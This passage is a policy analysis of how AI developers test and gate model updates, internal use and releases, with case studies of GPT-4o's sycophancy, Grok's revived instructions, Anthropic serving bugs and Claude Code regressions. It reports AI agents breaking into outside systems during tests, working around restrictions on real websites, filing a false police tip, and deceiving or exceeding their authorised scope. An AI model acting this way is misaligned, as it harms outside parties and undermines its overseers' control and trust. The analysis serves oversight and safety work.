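The developer can avoid this by comparing each update with the last version it fully assessed, instead of with the previous update. The fifth update then triggers an assessment, since 1.02^5 is about 1.104. OpenAI uses this kind of baseline in its six-month check under the EU Code, where it considers whether capabilities have materially changed since the last update to the report. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports serve the same purpose by covering all the company's public models every few months, however small the changes in between.

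Changes to different parts of a product can also combine. Suppose a developer lets a model send e-mail on Monday, relaxes a filter on personal data on Wednesday, and on Friday edits the system prompt so that the model asks fewer questions before it acts. Each change might be harmless alone, but together they could let the model send a customer's private records to a stranger without asking anyone. A threshold for each type of change would miss this, but a test of the whole product on Friday might catch it.

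OpenAI's framework contains the basis for a compromise because it distinguishes automated "scalable evaluations" from slower, more expensive "deep dives". A developer could run a short automated test on every change, including prompt edits, and reserve deep dives for when a change fails that test or accumulated changes pass a set limit. The short test would be the light check on the fast route in the earlier coverage formula.

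### Harm before release

A release gate can't prevent harm a model does while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test, before the question of releasing them came up.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and its main runs of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts), which it considered the riskiest work. Its monitoring did not cover all training runs and all other uses in which a model had tools.

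OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol models. For Astra, a more capable model then in development, it extended the requirement to every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Wider coverage is therefore expensive, and a company under pressure to save money might be tempted to bring the exemptions back.

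The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August 2026.

OpenAI's framework does restrict development, but only for the most dangerous models. If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra and would pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later confirmed a Critical rating for the model, the company's first. Pausing only part of the work is consistent with the framework if OpenAI had already specified the safeguards when it continued the rest, but outsiders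 would need the dates to check.

Anthropic's models also acted outside their tests. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

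Haiku 4.5 was already on sale to the public, so a stricter decision about its release would have come too late. A barrier between Anthropic's own work and real websites would have been more useful.

The developers' rules on internal use would probably not catch such cases, because they depend on scale or importance. Anthropic's Risk Reports must include any internal model that it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". OpenAI requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model that reaches the High level in cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's reviews also apply to large-scale rollouts. A capable agent with internet access may do damage in a single test run, which is not large-scale.

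Timing is another weakness. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. Staff could therefore use the model for some time before the company reaches that conclusion, and for another month before the public learns of it.

For internal work, a gate based on what a model can access would be better. Before a capable model first gets tools or an internet connection, someone could confirm that it is running in an isolated environment and that monitoring is on. This check could take minutes and would apply equally to training, evaluation and everyday use by staff. OpenAI's new monitoring requirement is close to this because it depends on how capable the model is and whether a run involves tools, not on how many people use the model.

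### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of Astra planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than the previous version on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting its own actions.

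OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is good evidence that its gate for new models can stop a release, because the decision was commercially costly. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it came a day before DevDay, OpenAI's event for developers, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. A gate that has never stopped a release might be working well or might be a formality, but OpenAI's was not a formality for at least this release.

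The evidence applies only to new model versions. It doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI could stop a system prompt edit on a Sunday night, or whether such an edit would go through the same evaluations as a new version.

The decision also suggests that OpenAI checks more than the danger thresholds in its framework. Those thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, but not deception. OpenAI may still have acted under the framework, since a safeguards report for a very capable model can rely on evidence that the model is rarely deceptive. Or it may have applied a separate internal standard that doesn't appear in the table.

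The reported results compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, which can miss faults that the two versions share. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already public. According to Jackson, the model had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It had created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. A new version that behaved just as badly would have passed a test requiring it only to be no worse than GPT-6 Astra.

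Cancelling the release did not remove the risk inside the company. OpenAI said it would keep building future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the faults. Jain said the company wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it". Jackson points out that the public has to take OpenAI's word for this, after several incidents in which the company's internal agents targeted outside organisations.

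Jackson approves of the decision but objects that OpenAI alone made it. Every developer has a financial reason to have the best model on the market, and a competitor with a similar model might have released its own. None of the state laws described above requires a regulator's approval before release. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, but both were already in use.

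The evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra came from OpenAI's own evaluations. An outside regulator that relied on the developer's results would learn only about what the developer had chosen to test. To decide independently, it would need its own tests, as the UK institute already has, and access to the model well before the planned release date.

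## Four episodes in which changes to AI products went wrong

Frontier developers' published policies rarely name changes to system prompts, default settings or serving software as reasons for a new assessment. In 2025 and 2026, changes to all three caused trouble for users, and so did further training of a model already in use. None of these changes caused a crash, so the developers had to discover the problems from the model's answers or from complaints about them.

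### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it agreed with users too much. The update came from further training, which rewards answers that score well on several measures. OpenAI added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main measure, which had been holding back sycophancy.

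The combined update then went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | The update went on to a user trial |
| Spot checks by expert testers | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
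| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of OpenAI's deployment tests measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The user trial was a poor substitute because OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had also trained the model partly to earn. A flattering model could do well in both training and the trial, much as CrowdStrike's faulty sensor passed every test that had a wildcard in field 21.

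The expert testers gave the best warning, though according to OpenAI nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a different account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the update was too quick to validate users, and three employees said the team created a channel to discuss the update's sycophancy. But users in the trial had preferred the new version and were more likely to return daily, and OpenAI released it.

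If that account is right, staff had found and named the fault before the release. On either account, the update could go ahead without the testers' approval, so their opinion was not a release gate.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. Users complained almost immediately, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. OpenAI began a rollback on Monday 28 April that took 24 hours, so the fault lasted about four days after the full release. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

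The rollback removed only part of the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version from late March to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. But chief executive Sam Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates, which included the March one, made ChatGPT too sycophantic. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters describe such harm throughout the spring and summer of 2025, so the April update, which was live for only a few days, can't explain most of it. If flattery contributed, the versions OpenAI kept may have done more harm than the one it withdrew.

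OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour, such as deception, as a reason to block a release even when user trials look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give expert testers more weight, and sometimes invite volunteers to try an update and comment on it before release. Seventeen months later, it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over deception, which suggests that it was willing to act on the first promise.

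The company concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to try to tell users about subtle changes. An announcement helps users connect different answers with a change in the product, but it doesn't catch faults before release.

### Grok's old instructions, July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, xAI had updated code that runs at a step before the chatbot. This unexpectedly brought back instructions that xAI had retired but not deleted. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

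xAI's staff traced the behaviour to three lines by running ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time to see what changes. The lines told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reply like a human and be engaging, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which made hateful replies to hateful posts likely.

This episode closely resembles Knight's accident with Power Peg, a trading function it had stopped using nine years earlier. Each company left retired material where the live system could still reach it, and a later change brought it back into use. Deleting that material would have prevented both failures.

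But the old code and the old instructions came back in different ways. Power Peg ran first on the one server without Knight's new code, so comparing all eight servers would have revealed the mismatch. At xAI, the update restored the old instructions, so every server could have been running the code that xAI had approved. To catch the fault, xAI would have needed to compare the finished prompt with an approved text. Checking only the file with the main instructions is not enough, because software can assemble a prompt from several pieces each time a request arrives.

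Power Peg was also broken, because it could no longer detect when an order was complete. Grok's instructions had no such defect and caused trouble because the model followed them. Musk had announced an improved Grok only days earlier, so xAI may never have tested the old instructions with the new version.

Knight and xAI both left the faulty system running after staff had seen signs of trouble. xAI noticed Grok's bad replies on the morning of 8 July but kept it active for at least three more hours, until 3 p.m., 16 hours after the faulty update at 11 p.m. the night before. Disabling Grok stopped the harm, whereas Knight's rollback spread Power Peg to seven more servers.

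Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to another possible cause. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had changed Grok's public instructions to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Both changes may have contributed. The timing fits xAI's account, because the problem peaked within a day of the code update. But xAI is the only source for that update, and it had a reason to blame a retired instruction rather than one it had just written.

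xAI's explanation mentions no test or review that the update had passed. After an unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025 had bypassed code review, xAI promised new checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. A rule about prompt edits might not have applied in July, when the new instructions arrived through a code update.

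In July xAI said it had removed the deprecated code and restructured the system, and it began publishing the new system prompt. Outsiders can use a published prompt to spot a bad instruction, provided the model receives nothing else.

### Anthropic's serving faults, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the software and servers that run its models. In one, starting on 5 August, the company sent about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spreads requests among servers (load balancing), and the share rose to a peak of 16% two days later.

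The routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the same user's next requests were likely to go there too. Suppose 100 users send ten messages each and 16% of the messages go to the wrong server. If each message is routed independently, about 83 users will get at least one bad answer. If the routing is completely sticky, 16 users will get ten bad answers each and the other 84 will get none. People who insisted that Claude had got worse and people who saw no difference could therefore both have been right. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message during the episode.

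On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some servers, which then occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. It rolled that change back on 2 September.

The third fault was a latent defect in a compiler. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the serving software picks from the most likely ones. Anthropic used an approximate method to find these words faster, but under some conditions the defect made this method miss the most likely word. A workaround that Anthropic wrote for a related bug in December 2024 happened to hide the defect. On 26 August, Anthropic removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying problem, and the defect began to affect answers.

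Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests and performance measures did not show the decline that users were reporting. The tests were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also did not run quality tests continuously on the live system, where they could have caught the routing fault. Its privacy rules are worth having, but they also slowed the investigation because they limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not reported.

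The Decoder reports that Anthropic identified the problems only after many complaints. The complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them to the load-balancing change.

An invented example shows how the fault could escape notice before then. Suppose a product has a million users, and about 1,000 of them complain on a normal day, give or take 100. If a fault affects 0.8% of users and one in 100 of those complains, it adds 80 complaints, which is within the normal variation. If it affects 16%, it adds 1,600.

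Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished installing the fix everywhere by 18 September. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the faults. It promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing of the live system, and better tools for investigating users' reports.

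The commenter Mike Hearn thought this relied too heavily on testing the model's answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes his remark about an "apparent absence of unit tests" (tests of one small piece of code). His criticism is strongest for the compiler defect. Unlike most questions people ask Claude, the question of which word has the highest probability has a single right answer, so a program can check the fast method against a slow, exact one.

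Such a test might sometimes have missed the defect, which appeared or disappeared depending on which other operations ran around it. Anthropic eventually switched to the exact method. It also added a test for unexpected characters, another fault that a program can detect without judging the whole answer.

### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

The Claude Code episode involved three types of change, each with its own schedule.

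| Change | Time live | Checks before release | Why they missed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April, 34 days | Internal tests | They showed slightly worse results, which Anthropic wrongly thought users would accept |
| Code to clear old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April, 15 days | Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by staff | The bug appeared only after an hour's idleness, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce |
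| A prompt line limiting the length of answers | 16 to 20 April, 4 days | Several weeks of internal testing | The set of evaluations was too narrow |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort setting to medium because, at high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. This was a poor decision. Anthropic explained the new default inside the product and made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. A change to a default should therefore count as consequential even when anyone can reverse it.

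The caching bug was harder to find. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning so that it can refer back to why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to clear that reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour away, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the program cleared it again on every later turn, and Claude kept working without its earlier reasoning. Staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

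Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change again. With access to all the relevant code, the newer Opus 4.7 model found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging, but a reviewer's value also depends on how many harmless changes it flags.

The prompt line instructed Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 words in a final answer, unless that answer needed more. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to measure their effect. In one evaluation, the line lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%, and Anthropic removed it.

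Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. It published its full explanation on 23 April, 50 days after the first change. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company had earlier attributed the problems to deliberate changes to speed and usage, angering users who felt dismissed.

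Nolan reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Anthropic's 3% figure describes the effect of one prompt line on one evaluation, so it does not contradict Kennedy's. Neither figure measures the combined effect of the three changes on a typical user.

Anthropic's main reform was a rule requiring a broad set of tests, on each model, for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It will also continue to measure the effect of individual lines in the prompt. The rule goes further than the published safety policies require, but Anthropic did not extend it to its other products.

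A broad set of tests also needs a rule for interpreting the results. If Anthropic runs 50 evaluations and each has an independent 5% chance of showing a drop by luck, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. A drop that appears in two models, as this one did, is more convincing.

Anthropic promised broader tests, gradual rollouts and soak periods (waits that give faults time to appear) for other changes that "could trade off against intelligence". Somebody has to decide which changes belong in this group. Staff might have left out the caching change because it was supposed to save time and money without making Claude less capable. The rule for prompts is harder to get wrong because it covers every prompt change.

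Anthropic also wants more of its staff to use the exact public version of Claude Code, which should help them run into the same faults as customers. Staff on an experimental version may never see those faults.

### Failures without a crash

| Failure | Type of change | Why checks missed the fault | What revealed it | Time from release to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | New router code | No required check of the installation | Huge unwanted share positions | 45 minutes of trading |
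| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Detection content | The checks shared a wrong count of inputs | Windows crashed | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, days to recover |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Further training | No test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI overrode testers' doubts | Users complained of flattery | About 4 days after full release |
| Grok, 2025 | Code that altered the instructions | xAI disclosed no checks | Offensive public posts | 16 hours |
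| Claude serving, 2025 | Routing, server settings and serving code | Tests were not sensitive enough | Users complained of worse answers | About a week to over a month |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Default setting, caching code and system prompt | Tests were too narrow, and one bug was rare | Users complained of worse answers | 4 to 34 days |

The AI faults lasted longer mainly because they gave no clear signal. A crashed computer stops responding, but when a model returns a flattering answer on time and in good English, the server records a success. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a classification of faults in the software that serves language models, calls a failure "silent" when the system passes every standard health check but fails at its task.

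More measurements don't necessarily help. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study by Pandey of seven ways AI agents fail in live use. In that study, no standard measure detected more than two of them. In one case, accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five rounds of testing while the variety of the outputs fell to less than a sixth of its earlier level.

Developers therefore relied heavily on users, who identified faults fastest when they were obvious. Grok's praise for Hitler was public and unmistakable, and xAI noticed it within hours. OpenAI's users needed a weekend to make the case that its model was too flattering. Claude's users took weeks to work out whether a few bad answers were just bad luck.

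Complaints are also an unreliable sign of a fault, because people often believe that a model has got worse when it hasn't. Willison (2025) makes this point in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* and notes one of the August faults as an exception, because Anthropic confirmed that a faulty rollout had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. A company that investigates every wave of complaints will waste a lot of time, but dismissing them all will sometimes leave a real fault in place for a month.

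### What the known incidents leave out

Outsiders can study only disclosed incidents, which are not a representative sample. *FailureAtlas* argues that obvious faults dominate bug reports because monitoring systems are built to catch them, while silent faults go unrecorded. All four episodes here became public because users noticed something wrong and kept complaining.

Open-source software has public bug reports, which give a glimpse of what may be missing. *Ekka* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing silent errors, collected 90 such errors from two widely used programs for serving language models. The tool also diagnosed four new errors, which the programs' developers confirmed. Companies that run private serving software probably have similar errors, but the public can't read their bug reports.

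Disclosure also makes candid companies look worse. OpenAI and Anthropic described the checks that had failed, while xAI explained much less. A developer missing from the table may have had better controls or less noticeable faults, or it may have been less willing to disclose its failures.

Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many changes went well. The closest thing to such a count comes from OpenAI, which made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year and withdrew one. With so few updates, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying failure rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%. No comparable public count exists for system prompt edits or changes to serving software.

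None of the four episodes caused the kind of catastrophic harm that frontier safety policies address, such as help with a biological weapon. They are evidence that faulty changes can pass a developer's checks, but not of how likely such a change is to cause a catastrophe. Users reported these faults because the answers annoyed, offended or failed them. If a change made a model more willing to help with a weapon, the person it helped would have no reason to complain, and most other users would not see a difference.
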